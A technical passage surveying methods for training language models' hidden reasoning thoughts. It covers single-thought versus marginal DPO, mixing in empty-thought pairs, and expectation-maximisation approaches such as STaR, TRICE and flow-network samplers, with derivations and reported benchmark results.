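Let $h(z,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)}$. The single-thought loss uses $\sigma(h(z_1,y_1)-h(z_2,y_2))$ as the predicted probability that response $y_1$ beats $y_2$. The average loss is lowest when every prediction equals the true probability, $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, which requires $h(z,y)=r(x,y)+c$ with the same constant $c$ for every thought and response to the prompt. Solving for the policy gives the same joint optimum as reinforcement learning with a penalty on the whole output, so the responses follow the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$.

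The marginal loss computes its predictions from $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, so the same argument gives that reweighting directly. Both losses therefore have the same best distribution over responses.

The two losses constrain the thoughts differently. The marginal loss depends only on how often the policy gives each response. In the earlier example of a treatment for a rash, the model could switch to unsound reasoning every time without increasing the marginal loss, provided it recommended the treatment as often as before. The single-thought loss would increase, because its only optimum preserves the original 80/20 split. A developer who cares about the reasoning might therefore prefer the single-thought loss even if the marginal loss were easy to compute.

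The agreement on responses doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum for any set of pairwise preferences, as long as every candidate has some chance of being in a pair. If both members of each pair come independently from the same sampling distribution, two thoughts that lead to the same response are paired with the same candidates and preferred equally often. The optimum therefore gives them the same $h$, and the problem reduces to the marginal one. Without Bradley-Terry preferences, however, the shared optimum can depend on which responses the developer samples most.

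Real training is far from these conditions. A prompt may have only one pair, and a reward model with fixed scores always picks the same winner. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two samples grows, so the result depends on when training stops and which thoughts the software happened to sample. The practical objections to the single-thought loss are therefore variance and limited data.

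### One thought as a noisy estimate

The single-thought gradient also starts out correct on average. Differentiating the marginal probability gives

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y)}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\big]$$

The marginal gradient is thus an average over the thoughts that could have led to the response. At the first update, the policy is still the model that wrote the training samples, so the thought attached to a response is a random draw from the distribution used in that average. Both losses also weight all pairs equally at that point, so averaging the single-thought gradient over possible thoughts gives the marginal gradient.

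This result is again an inference, not a published theorem, and it depends on hiding the thoughts from the judge. If the judge had read them, the thoughts in the chosen samples would no longer be typical of their responses. Bias still appears later in training, because the policy moves away from the model that wrote the samples and each pair's weight begins to depend on its thoughts.

Even an unbiased estimate can be very noisy. To see how much randomness thoughts add, Zhu and colleagues sampled five outputs per question from each of three models, with and without thoughts. The variance of the output's log-probability was 10.2 times as high with thoughts for one model, 3.7 times for another and 1.2 times for the third. Thoughts made up 55% to 64% of the tokens and were harder to predict per token than the responses. These figures support the argument only indirectly, because they are based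 on log-probabilities rather than gradients.

### Mixing in an empty thought

Zhu and colleagues propose bias-variance optimised preference optimisation, which adds a second set of training pairs without thoughts. The software inserts the end-of-thought marker at the start of the model's turn, so the model has to respond immediately. The judge ranks these direct responses, and DPO trains on the best and worst of them, $y'_c$ and $y'_r$:

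$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{empty}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'_c\mid x,\varnothing)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'_c\mid x,\varnothing)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'_r\mid x,\varnothing)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'_r\mid x,\varnothing)}\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty thought. The paper's formula also contains the probability of writing an empty thought, but that factor is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The loss therefore gives no direct credit to any thought, or even to the decision not to think. It can change the thoughts only through the weights that the policy uses for both thoughts and responses.

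The method takes a weighted average of the two gradients, $g_{\text{single}}$ from the pairs with thoughts and $g_{\text{empty}}$ from the pairs without them:

$$g_{\text{mix}}=\alpha\,g_{\text{single}}+(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{empty}}$$

The first theorem concerns the variance that comes from sampling thoughts, with the prompt and responses held fixed. The empty-thought gradient has none, so

$$\text{Var}_z(g_{\text{mix}})=\alpha^2\,\text{Var}_z(g_{\text{single}})$$

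With $\alpha=0.5$, this variance falls to a quarter. The theorem is correct but does little to show whether the empty-thought gradient is useful. Replacing $g_{\text{empty}}$ with zero would reduce the variance by the same amount, simply by making the steps smaller. The mixture helps only if the empty-thought gradient points in roughly the same direction as the marginal gradient.

The second theorem takes this into account by minimising the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Let $b_s$ and $b_e$ be the biases of the single-thought and empty-thought gradients, meaning their averages minus the marginal gradient. The best weight is

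$$\alpha^*=\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_e-\Sigma_{se})+\lVert b_e\rVert^2-b_s^{\top}b_e}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_{\text{single}}-g_{\text{empty}}\rVert^2}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of the empty-thought gradient, $\Sigma_{se}$ is the covariance between the two gradients, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With this weight, the error of the mixture is never greater than that of the better gradient alone.

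An invented example with one parameter shows how much the weight matters. Suppose the single-thought gradient is unbiased with variance 4, the empty-thought gradient has bias 0.5 and variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

| Weight on the single-thought gradient | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 (single-thought only) | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 0.24 (optimal) | 0.95 |
| 0 (empty-thought only) | 1.25 |

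Equal weights greatly improve on the single-thought gradient here, but do slightly worse than the empty-thought gradient alone.

The formula can't be used directly because both biases depend on the marginal gradient, which nobody can compute. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in all their experiments. The guarantee applies only to the optimal weight, so it doesn't cover the models they trained.

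They also connect the error to the speed of training. After $K$ steps of size $\eta$, the average squared length of the marginal gradient is at most

$$\frac{2\,(\mathcal{L}_0-\mathcal{L}^*)}{K\eta}+B^2+\eta\lambda\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ and $\mathcal{L}^*$ are the starting and lowest possible values of the marginal loss, $B$ and $\sigma^2$ bound the bias and variance of the gradient estimate, and $\lambda$ bounds how quickly the true gradient can change. Longer training shrinks the first term, but not the other two. The weight that minimizes mean squared error also minimizes this bound when $\eta\lambda=1$, the largest step the theorem allows. With smaller steps, variance matters less and the best weight moves towards the less biased gradient. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which scales the step separately for each parameter.

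### Results on three reasoning models

The experiments used three models that had learned to reason by imitating outputs from DeepSeek's R1 models but had received no preference training. Each model wrote five outputs for every UltraFeedback prompt, and ArmoRM ranked them by their responses alone. Zhu and colleagues compared the mixed method with ordinary DPO and with SimPO, a variant that needs no reference policy. They tested every model with its usual thoughts and with thinking turned off.

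The table gives win rates on the two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval win rates are length-controlled. The last column gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks, with thinking on.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard, thinking | Arena-Hard, no thoughts | AlpacaEval, thinking | AlpacaEval, no thoughts | Math average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | None | 16.3 | 16.7 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 60.5 |
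| R1-Qwen-7B | DPO | 19.1 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 61.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Mixed | 24.2 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 62.3 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | None | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 44.7 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | DPO | 5.1 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Mixed | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 48.7 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | None | 65.4 | 65.2 | 39.6 | 31.8 | 74.7 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | DPO | 68.7 | 61.6 | 44.3 | 40.0 | 75.2 |
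| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Mixed | 71.5 | 66.8 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 76.1 |

The mixed method beat DPO and SimPO on both chat benchmarks for all three models, with and without thoughts. Some of the leads could be chance, such as the 2.8 points over DPO on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts for the largest model, but a lead in every comparison is hard to attribute to chance alone. The lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was largest for R1-Qwen-7B and smallest for the Qwen3 model, and the models rank in the same order by how much variance their thoughts added. That fits the variance explanation, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

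It's less clear that the training improved the thoughts. After mixed training, R1-Qwen-7B did about as well with thinking turned off as with it on, just as it had before training. With thinking on, the Qwen3 model scored clearly higher on Arena-Hard but lower on AlpacaEval. Much of the improvement on chat seems to come from better responses, with or without a thought before them.

The math results are more encouraging, because the training data were general conversations. R1-Qwen-1.5B improved the most, by 4.0 points, but DPO alone gained 3.1. The mixed method beat DPO by about one point for each model, mainly because of harder problems such as those in the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, where it led by about three points. On MATH-500, all three models scored slightly lower with the mixed method than with DPO.

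### Did the mixed method have more data?

The mixed method uses two pairs for each prompt, one with thoughts and one without. Zhu and colleagues don't specify which pairs DPO received, but it was probably only those with thoughts. If so, the mixed method trained on twice as many pairs and judge's verdicts as DPO, since each method made one pass through its data. Outputs without thoughts are shorter, so the extra pairs would add about 30% to 55% more text, based on the paper's length figures.

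The gains could also come simply from having a second pair per prompt, which provides more information about what the judge likes. The second pair would also train the model directly to respond without thoughts, which could explain much of the mixed method's lead in that mode. DPO even lowered the Qwen3 model's Arena-Hard score when it responded without thoughts, from 65.2 to 61.6.

The results show that the mixed recipe works well, but not that lower variance is the reason. Two runs that the paper does not report would help settle this. One would train DPO on two pairs with thoughts for each prompt, and the other would train only on the pairs without thoughts.

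### Later work on training the policy

Some later methods add a separate training signal for the thoughts instead of improving the estimate of the marginal loss. *Reasoning Matters* (2026), which deals with models that reason about images, argues that comparing whole outputs doesn't separate a preference for the reasoning from a preference for the answer, so a model can learn shortcuts to the answer while its reasoning improves little. It keeps the usual loss and adds another for the reasoning, using a tree search to find good examples and token pruning to produce bad ones.

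Liu and colleagues use a checklist judge that reads the thoughts, and they score each thought as a whole. They consider individual steps too hard to judge in open-ended tasks, where a preference may depend on the user's intent or on a trade-off between aims. Both approaches require someone to decide what good reasoning looks like, which the marginal loss was supposed to avoid.

### When the thoughts belong to the judge

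A similar sum arises when a preference model writes its own thoughts. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, train a model that writes a critique $o$ of a response and then answers the question "Is this response good?" The probability $p(\text{yes}\mid x,y,o)$ serves as the response's score. Averaging over critiques gives the probability that the chosen response wins:

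$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{o_c}\big[p(\text{yes}\mid x,y_c,o_c)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{o_c}\big[p(\text{yes}\mid x,y_c,o_c)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{o_r}\big[p(\text{yes}\mid x,y_r,o_r)\big]}$$

This is a ratio of expectations, so Jensen's inequality doesn't give a usable bound on its logarithm. The inequality gives a lower bound on the log of each expectation, which works for the numerator, but the denominator needs an upper bound. A lower bound is enough in *RationalRewards* (2026), where one rationale explains the whole comparison and training only has to make the recorded verdict more probable.

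Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient directly from four critiques per response. This is much more practical than it would be for a poem, because the model has to predict only one word after each critique. Two weights determine the update. The first is the estimated probability that the model would prefer the wrong response, so pairs it already ranks correctly count for less. The second is each critique's share of the total "yes" probability across the critiques of that response. For example, if two critiques of the chosen response lead to "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their shares are 75% and 25%, and training makes the first critique more likely. For the rejected response, training makes the critiques with larger shares less likely.

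With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method correctly predicted 70.4% of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness and 85.4% of those about math solutions. A model trained with GRPO to name the better response scored 64.7% and 53.7%. With a smaller Llama model, removing the first weight reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on math.

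## Rationale training by expectation-maximisation

A preference loss has to make the rejected response less probable, and lower bounds on the marginal probability can't guarantee that. Training on a math problem with a known answer $y^*$ avoids this difficulty because it only has to make that answer more probable. The data contain the question and the answer but are missing the thought. Statisticians have used expectation-maximisation (EM) to fit models with missing data since the 1970s. Several ways of training thoughts are versions of EM, and much of the method still applies when a judge's score replaces the known answer.

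### A likelihood with the thought missing

The quantity to raise is $\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, the log of the answer's marginal probability, which is a sum over thoughts. Its gradient is the same average over thoughts as in the marginal preference loss, written here with the weights shown:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_z\frac{\pi_\theta(z,y^*\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z,y^*\mid x)$$

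By Bayes' rule, the fraction is $\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y^*)$, the probability that the policy wrote thought $z$ given that it went on to write the right answer. This is the posterior probability of the thought, while $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ is its prior probability. EM raises the answer's log-probability in two alternating steps. For any distribution $q$ over thoughts,

$$\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z,y^*\mid x)}{q(z)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y^*)\big)$$

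The divergence is never negative, so the first part is a lower bound on the answer's log-probability. The expectation step holds the policy fixed and sets $q$ to the posterior, which makes the divergence zero and the bound exact. The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and raises the bound by training the policy on thoughts drawn from $q$, each followed by the known answer. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the model wrote the thoughts. Because the bound was exact before the maximisation step, the answer's log-probability rises by at least as much as the bound does.

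Suppose the policy writes thought A 80% of the time and thought B 20% of the time, and gets the right answer with probability 0.25 after A and 0.75 after B. The joint probabilities of each thought and a right answer are $0.8\times0.25=0.20$ for A and $0.2\times0.75=0.15$ for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.35, gives posterior weights of about 0.57 and 0.43. If the maximisation step fits these weights exactly, they become the new prior probabilities of A and B.

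| Round | Thought A | Thought B | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% | 46% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 13% | 87% | 69% |

Each round triples the odds of B against A, because B is three times as likely to lead to the answer.

The table keeps the chances of 0.25 and 0.75 fixed. But the maximisation step also trains the answer tokens, so a flexible policy could learn in one round to write $y^*$ after either thought. The posterior would then equal the prior, and the shares would stay at 57% and 43%. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* suggests that something like this happens on math problems, where the policy memorises the answer even after poor reasoning when the loss puts a large weight on the answer tokens.

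### STaR: keep what works

Sampling directly from the posterior is hard because a model writes from left to right and the answer comes last. The simplest method is to sample many attempts from the policy and discard those that fail. Out of 100 attempts in the example, 80 would use thought A, of which 20 would succeed, and 20 would use thought B, of which 15 would succeed. Of the 35 successful attempts, 57% would use A and 43% would use B, matching the posterior.

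*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds its training loop around this filter. It uses GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and for common-sense questions it starts from only ten worked examples of reasoning. The model makes one attempt at each training question, always choosing the most probable next token. The software keeps the attempts that end in the right answer and fine-tunes the original model on them. The improved model then tries all the questions again.

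When the model gets a question wrong, the software shows it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. If the model then reaches the answer, the software removes the hint and adds the reasoning to the training data, as though the model had written it unaided.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA, accuracy (%) | GSM8K, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
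| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times the model's size, scored 73.0% on it. Hints helped on CommonsenseQA but made little difference on GSM8K. They also sped up learning to add long numbers. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. Without them, the model generally had to master each length before it made progress on the next.

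STaR only approximates the expectation step, because a single most-probable attempt is not a random draw from the posterior. Hinted reasoning comes from another distribution, since a model that can see the answer may write things it would almost never write otherwise. STaR doesn't reweight these samples to correct for the difference.

Even an exact sample from the posterior can contain bad reasoning. Suppose a policy reasons soundly 10% of the time and is then always right, and otherwise guesses among five options. Sound reasoning then produces correct answers in 10% of all attempts and lucky guesses in $0.9\times0.2=18\%$, so 64% of the correct attempts kept for training would be guesses. With two options, it would be 82%. Repeated rounds still increase the share of sound reasoning, because it succeeds more often, but its odds relative to guessing grow fivefold per round with five options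 and only twofold with two. An unsound shortcut that always gives the right answer would never become less common relative to sound reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues saw this problem in practice. When they sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, the model more often reached those answers through wrong reasoning, and training on these attempts made it worse. Some of the thoughts behind correct CommonsenseQA answers contained only the claims that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it. On average, though, the reasoning seems to have improved. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation higher.

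### The questions that the filter neglects

In STaR, the model learns nothing from a question it fails both with and without the hint. This excludes the questions that are hardest for the model, which in the final runs were about 13% of the training questions on CommonsenseQA and 71% on GSM8K.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, trace the neglect to the objective. STaR approximates a policy gradient, which raises the probability of a right answer, while EM raises its logarithm. The two gradients differ by a factor:

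$$\nabla\,\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

A question the model answers correctly 90% of the time therefore gets 90 times the weight of one it answers correctly 1% of the time. The log-likelihood gives both a weight of one.

In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) find a similar weighting in GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. They describe this bias towards easy questions as previously unnoticed, although Phan's team had made the same argument about STaR two years earlier. GRPO reduces the bias by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a question with success rate $p$ and a large group of samples, the weight becomes $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is 3 at 90% and about 0.1 at 1%, a thirtyfold difference.

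Equal weights require posterior samples for hard questions, which take many attempts to get. At a success rate of 1%, filtering takes about 100 attempts to find one usable thought.

### TRICE: remember the last success

Phan and colleagues spread that work over all of training. Their method, TRICE, stores one thought for each training question, which the model first writes with a hint that may include the answer. At each step, the current policy writes a fresh thought for each question in the batch, which replaces the stored one only if it reaches the right answer. Training then raises the probability of the stored thought, provided that it is correct.

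This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution by making a long series of random changes to a current sample. The standard rule accepts a proposed thought $\tilde z$ in place of the stored $z$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,\tilde z)}{\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)}\right\}$$

In TRICE the thought ends by stating the answer, so each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to accepting every correct proposal. If the policy were fixed, the stored thoughts would gradually become true draws from the posterior. Because the policy keeps changing, older stored thoughts are somewhat out of date, especially for hard questions, where successes are rare. But once a hard question has one stored success, the question contributes to every batch in which it appears.

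The second part of TRICE is a control variate, a quantity that averages zero and tends to move with the estimate, so that subtracting it removes noise without changing the average. The gradient of the fresh thought's log-probability has this property. With $z'$ as the stored thought after the update, the contribution of one question is

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z'\mid x)-\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tilde z\mid x)$$

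Here $\beta$ is an estimate of the model's current accuracy, taken from the other questions in the batch. It is unrelated to the penalty strength, which has the same symbol. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and the fresh thought is correct, $z'$ and $\tilde z$ are the same text, and its weight is only $1-0.9=0.1$. If the fresh thought is wrong, training raises the probability of the stored thought with a weight of 1 and lowers that of the wrong one with a weight of 0.9, so the model also learns from its failures, which STaR discards. As accuracy approaches 100%, nearly all contributions shrink towards zero, and so does the noise.

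Phan's team tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, using GSM8K and 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a short series of vectors placed before the prompt.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy (%) | GSM8K, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no reasoning | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
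| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| TRICE, starting from human-written reasoning | 76.7 | 77.7 |

TRICE beat STaR by 10.8 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 21.2 points on GSM8K. By the end of training, it had found a correct thought for about 99% of the training questions on both benchmarks, compared with 92% and 80% for STaR. On GSM8K it also beat a model tuned directly on human-written solutions, which scored 58.6%. Phan and colleagues suggest that imitating human solutions may mostly teach a model how people phrase their reasoning.

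STaR probably performed below its best here. Most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks had only 150 training questions, and STaR trains many times on each batch of kept thoughts. It ended up repeating one fixed set of thoughts almost word for word, so the next round of attempts added nothing new.

Rejection sampling, which tries each question several times and averages over the successes, scored higher than TRICE on GSM8K, although the paper's discussion claims that TRICE beat all three strong baselines. Even the TRICE run that started from human-written reasoning didn't overtake it. TRICE's clearer advantage on GSM8K is speed, since it reached high accuracy on the training questions much sooner with the same compute per step. Rejection sampling may therefore be good enough for questions that a model already solves fairly often.

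### Flow networks: train a sampler

A stored thought helps only with the question it was written for. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, instead train a second copy of the model to write thoughts from the posterior. They call this amortised inference because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and a thought for a new question then takes only ordinary sampling.

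They use a generative flow network, a policy trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. The reward of a thought $z$ is the joint probability $R(z)=\pi_0(z,y^*\mid x)$ under the original model $\pi_0$. A sampler $q$ that matches these proportions samples from the posterior without computing the sum over all thoughts.

The training loss checks the proportions within a single thought. Take two points, $i$ and $j$, at which the thought could have stopped. The sampler could stop at $i$, or continue to $j$ and stop there, and the ratio of those probabilities should equal the ratio of the two rewards. The loss adds up the squared error in this balance over all pairs of points:

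$$\left(\log\frac{R(z_{1:i})\;q(z_{i+1:j}\mid z_{1:i})\;q(\text{stop}\mid z_{1:j})}{R(z_{1:j})\;q(\text{stop}\mid z_{1:i})}\right)^{2}$$

A perfect sampler makes all these errors zero, so the training thoughts can come from any source, including old samples and human demonstrations. Ordinary policy-gradient training, by contrast, should use samples from the current policy.

Hu's team tested the method on sums and differences of several numbers. They gave GPT-J a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time, so the thought had to break each problem into calculator steps. They trained the model on 50 worked demonstrations and 1,000 more problems with answers only. The training problems had three or four numbers, and the test also included problems with five.

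| Training | Three numbers, accuracy (%) | Four numbers, accuracy (%) | Five numbers, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised learning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Flow network | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO did worse than putting 20 examples in the prompt. Hu and colleagues blame the reward, which comes from the original model's probabilities and doesn't reliably separate good reasoning from bad. PPO found high-reward thoughts that weren't valid calculator calls. The flow network used the same kind of reward but had to spread its probability over many thoughts, so a few badly overrated ones did less harm. This is relevant to learned preference scores, which also have errors.

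They also trained GPT-J to tell opinions from facts in sentences from film reviews, with a thought giving the reason. With ten labelled examples, the flow network reached 71.4% accuracy, against 64.3% for supervised learning on the labels. The maximisation step, which fine-tunes the model on the sampled thoughts and labels, raised this to 75.2%. With 20 examples, this step lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 78.7%, and with 50, the supervised baseline was slightly ahead of the flow network alone. The flow network also took a majority vote over ten thoughts for each test sentence, so voting may account for some of its lead. The paper doesn't compare flow networks with STaR or TRICE.

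### Samplers that can see the answer

Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried to train a sampler that sees the correct answer, since this should make useful thoughts easier to find. The attempt failed because the sampler's thoughts sometimes shrank until they were empty. When careful tuning prevented that, the sampler copied the reasoning the model produces without the answer almost to the end, then added the correct answer whether or not it followed from that reasoning.

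The shrinking comes from the correction for the hint. A hinted thought $z$ should be weighted in proportion to $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)/q(z\mid x,y^*)$, so that thoughts plausible only with the answer in view count for little. This ratio is a product over tokens. If each token of a 1,000-token thought is 1% less probable without the hint, the whole thought gets a weight of about 0.00004, and shorter thoughts get larger weights simply because they have fewer tokens.

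Zhou and colleagues return to hinted samplers but take the geometric mean of the ratio over the tokens, which is 0.99 in the example. This adds some bias but greatly reduces the noise. They then multiply this mean by the share of sampled answers that are correct after the thought. They train the sampler on thoughts that the unaided model wrote, weighted by how often those thoughts led to correct answers. They report consistent gains over strong baselines on two generations of Qwen models.

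They also qualify their earlier advice to compute the answer's probability instead of sampling it. When an answer can be phrased in many acceptable ways, scoring one randomly chosen phrasing can be noisier than sampling answers and checking them, so here they sample.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) note in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* that a model trained only on hinted thoughts may also do poorly in use, when it can't see the answer. They use one model with two prompts, one that asks for a thought and then an answer, and one that supplies the answer and asks for the reasoning behind it. One of the prompts is picked at random for each training example. The reward for a thought is the log-probability of the correct answer after it, and a penalty keeps the mixture of hinted and unhinted thoughts close to the unhinted ones. Without the penalty,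 a thought that just states the answer would earn a high reward.

The method improved on the base model by 12.4% and on the best earlier method without an answer checker by 2.3%. The earlier methods typically sampled thoughts from the question alone, so also showing the answer seems to help, but only modestly.

### From right answers to preference scores

A request for a poem has no $y^*$, so a judge's score has to take its place. In the posterior, the known answer acts as a weight on each sampled output: 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Any other non-negative weight $w$ can do the same job:

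$$q(z,y)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$$

Xu derives this form of EM for a general reward, which may come from a learned reward model. The expectation step reweights complete outputs by their rewards, and the maximisation step trains the policy to imitate the reweighted outputs, including their thoughts. If both steps are exact, the expected reward never falls from one round to the next. When the reward comes from a reward model, this guarantee covers only the model's score, and people may still like the responses less.

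Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so they need converting into weights. One choice is the exponentiated score, $w=e^{r/\beta}$, which gives the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a penalty. The known-answer posterior is a special case, with $\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$ as the score and $\beta=1$. Another choice is the probability of beating a fixed comparison response, $w=\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y_0))$. The table shows how each choice would divide the training weight among four sampled responses when the comparison response scores 1.5.

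| Score | Win probability | Exponentiated, $\beta=1$ | Exponentiated, $\beta=0.25$ | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 19% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 24% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | 41% | 64% | 98% | 100% |

A cruder method is to train on only the best of several samples, which exponentiated weights approach as $\beta$ shrinks. This requires only a ranking, but the best sample gets the same weight whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin, and the model learns nothing from the other responses. Thought preference optimisation picks its chosen sample this way and recovers some of the lost information by also training on the worst sample.

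The choice of weight affects which thoughts training favours. Suppose responses after a cautious thought always score 1, while those after a bold thought score 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both thoughts have an average score of 1. With exponentiated scores and $\beta=1$, the cautious thought gets a weight of $e\approx2.72$ and the bold one $(1+e^2)/2\approx4.19$, so training makes the bold thought more common. With win probabilities against a response that scores 1, both get a weight of 0.5. Exponentiated scores therefore favour thoughts that occasionally lead to excellent responses or to responses the reward model overrates.

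Repeating the two steps adds to this danger. If each round starts from the newly trained policy, after $k$ exact rounds the original policy has been reweighted by $e^{kr/\beta}$, as if the developer had divided the penalty strength by $k$. This is welcome when the answer is known, since the ideal policy always answers correctly, but with a learned score each round further weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A developer can avoid this by always computing the weights relative to the original model.

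Preference scores avoid one of STaR's problems, which is that a hard math question may yield no correct attempts to train on. Among eight mediocre poems, some will usually score higher than others, so every prompt can provide a training signal.

The algorithm that Xu tested departs from exact EM, so the guarantee no longer applies. It rescales the rewards within each batch, passes them through the logistic function and subtracts the average, so below-average outputs get negative weights. It keeps every sample, unlike best-of-several selection, and drops GRPO's correction for the difference between the policy that wrote the samples and the one in training. Its results were close to GRPO's. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 88.8% to GRPO's 86.7% on GSM8K and 74.2% to 73.0% on a set of harder problems. With a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly ahead on the harder set, 81.6% to 80.8%. All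 of these problems had checkable answers, so the experiments don't test the step to preference scores.

Flow networks can also use exponentiated rewards. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) trains a model that reasons about images to write thoughts with probability proportional to $e^{R}$. At test time, the model samples several thoughts and produces an answer from each, and a separate frozen scorer chooses among them. The reward $R$ still depends on a reference answer.

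### Long reference answers

Mathematical proofs lie between sums and poems. A dataset may supply a correct proof, but software can't easily check whether a different one is valid. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* trains on such data with the lower bound from Jensen's inequality, which is the EM bound with $q$ set to the policy's own prior, so no separate sampler is necessary. In the example with thoughts A and B, this bound is −1.17, while the true log-probability is −1.05. For one sampled thought, the gradient estimate is

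$$\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The log-probability of the reference answer serves as the thought's reward, while the answer tokens get ordinary supervised training.

On short-answer math problems, the tighter version of the bound, which uses several thoughts at once, did about as well on test questions without an answer checker as reinforcement learning did with one. The next experiments used a dataset in which the checker couldn't handle at least 40% of the answers, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged those the checker couldn't confirm. When scored by the checker and the Llama model together, the bound did slightly better than reinforcement learning, especially on the problems that the checker couldn't handle. When scored by the checker alone, it improved more slowly than reinforcement learning.

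Models trained with thoughts gave higher probability to unseen reference proofs than models given supervised training without thoughts, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The supervised part of the gradient was essential for proofs, and the model ended up worse without it, whereas a small weight on that part had worked best for the short-answer problems. According to the paper, this is because a thought about a short problem contains nearly the whole solution, while a thought about a proof is an outline, and writing the proof from it takes further skill. Plans for emails and poems resemble these outlines, so preference training probably needs to improve the writing as well as the plan.

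Nobody graded the proofs these models wrote, so the higher probabilities don't show that the models prove more theorems. The reward also depends on the probability of one reference proof, so a thought that leads to a different valid proof gets a lower reward, even though a judge might prefer that proof.

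## Thoughts rewarded for predicting the next words

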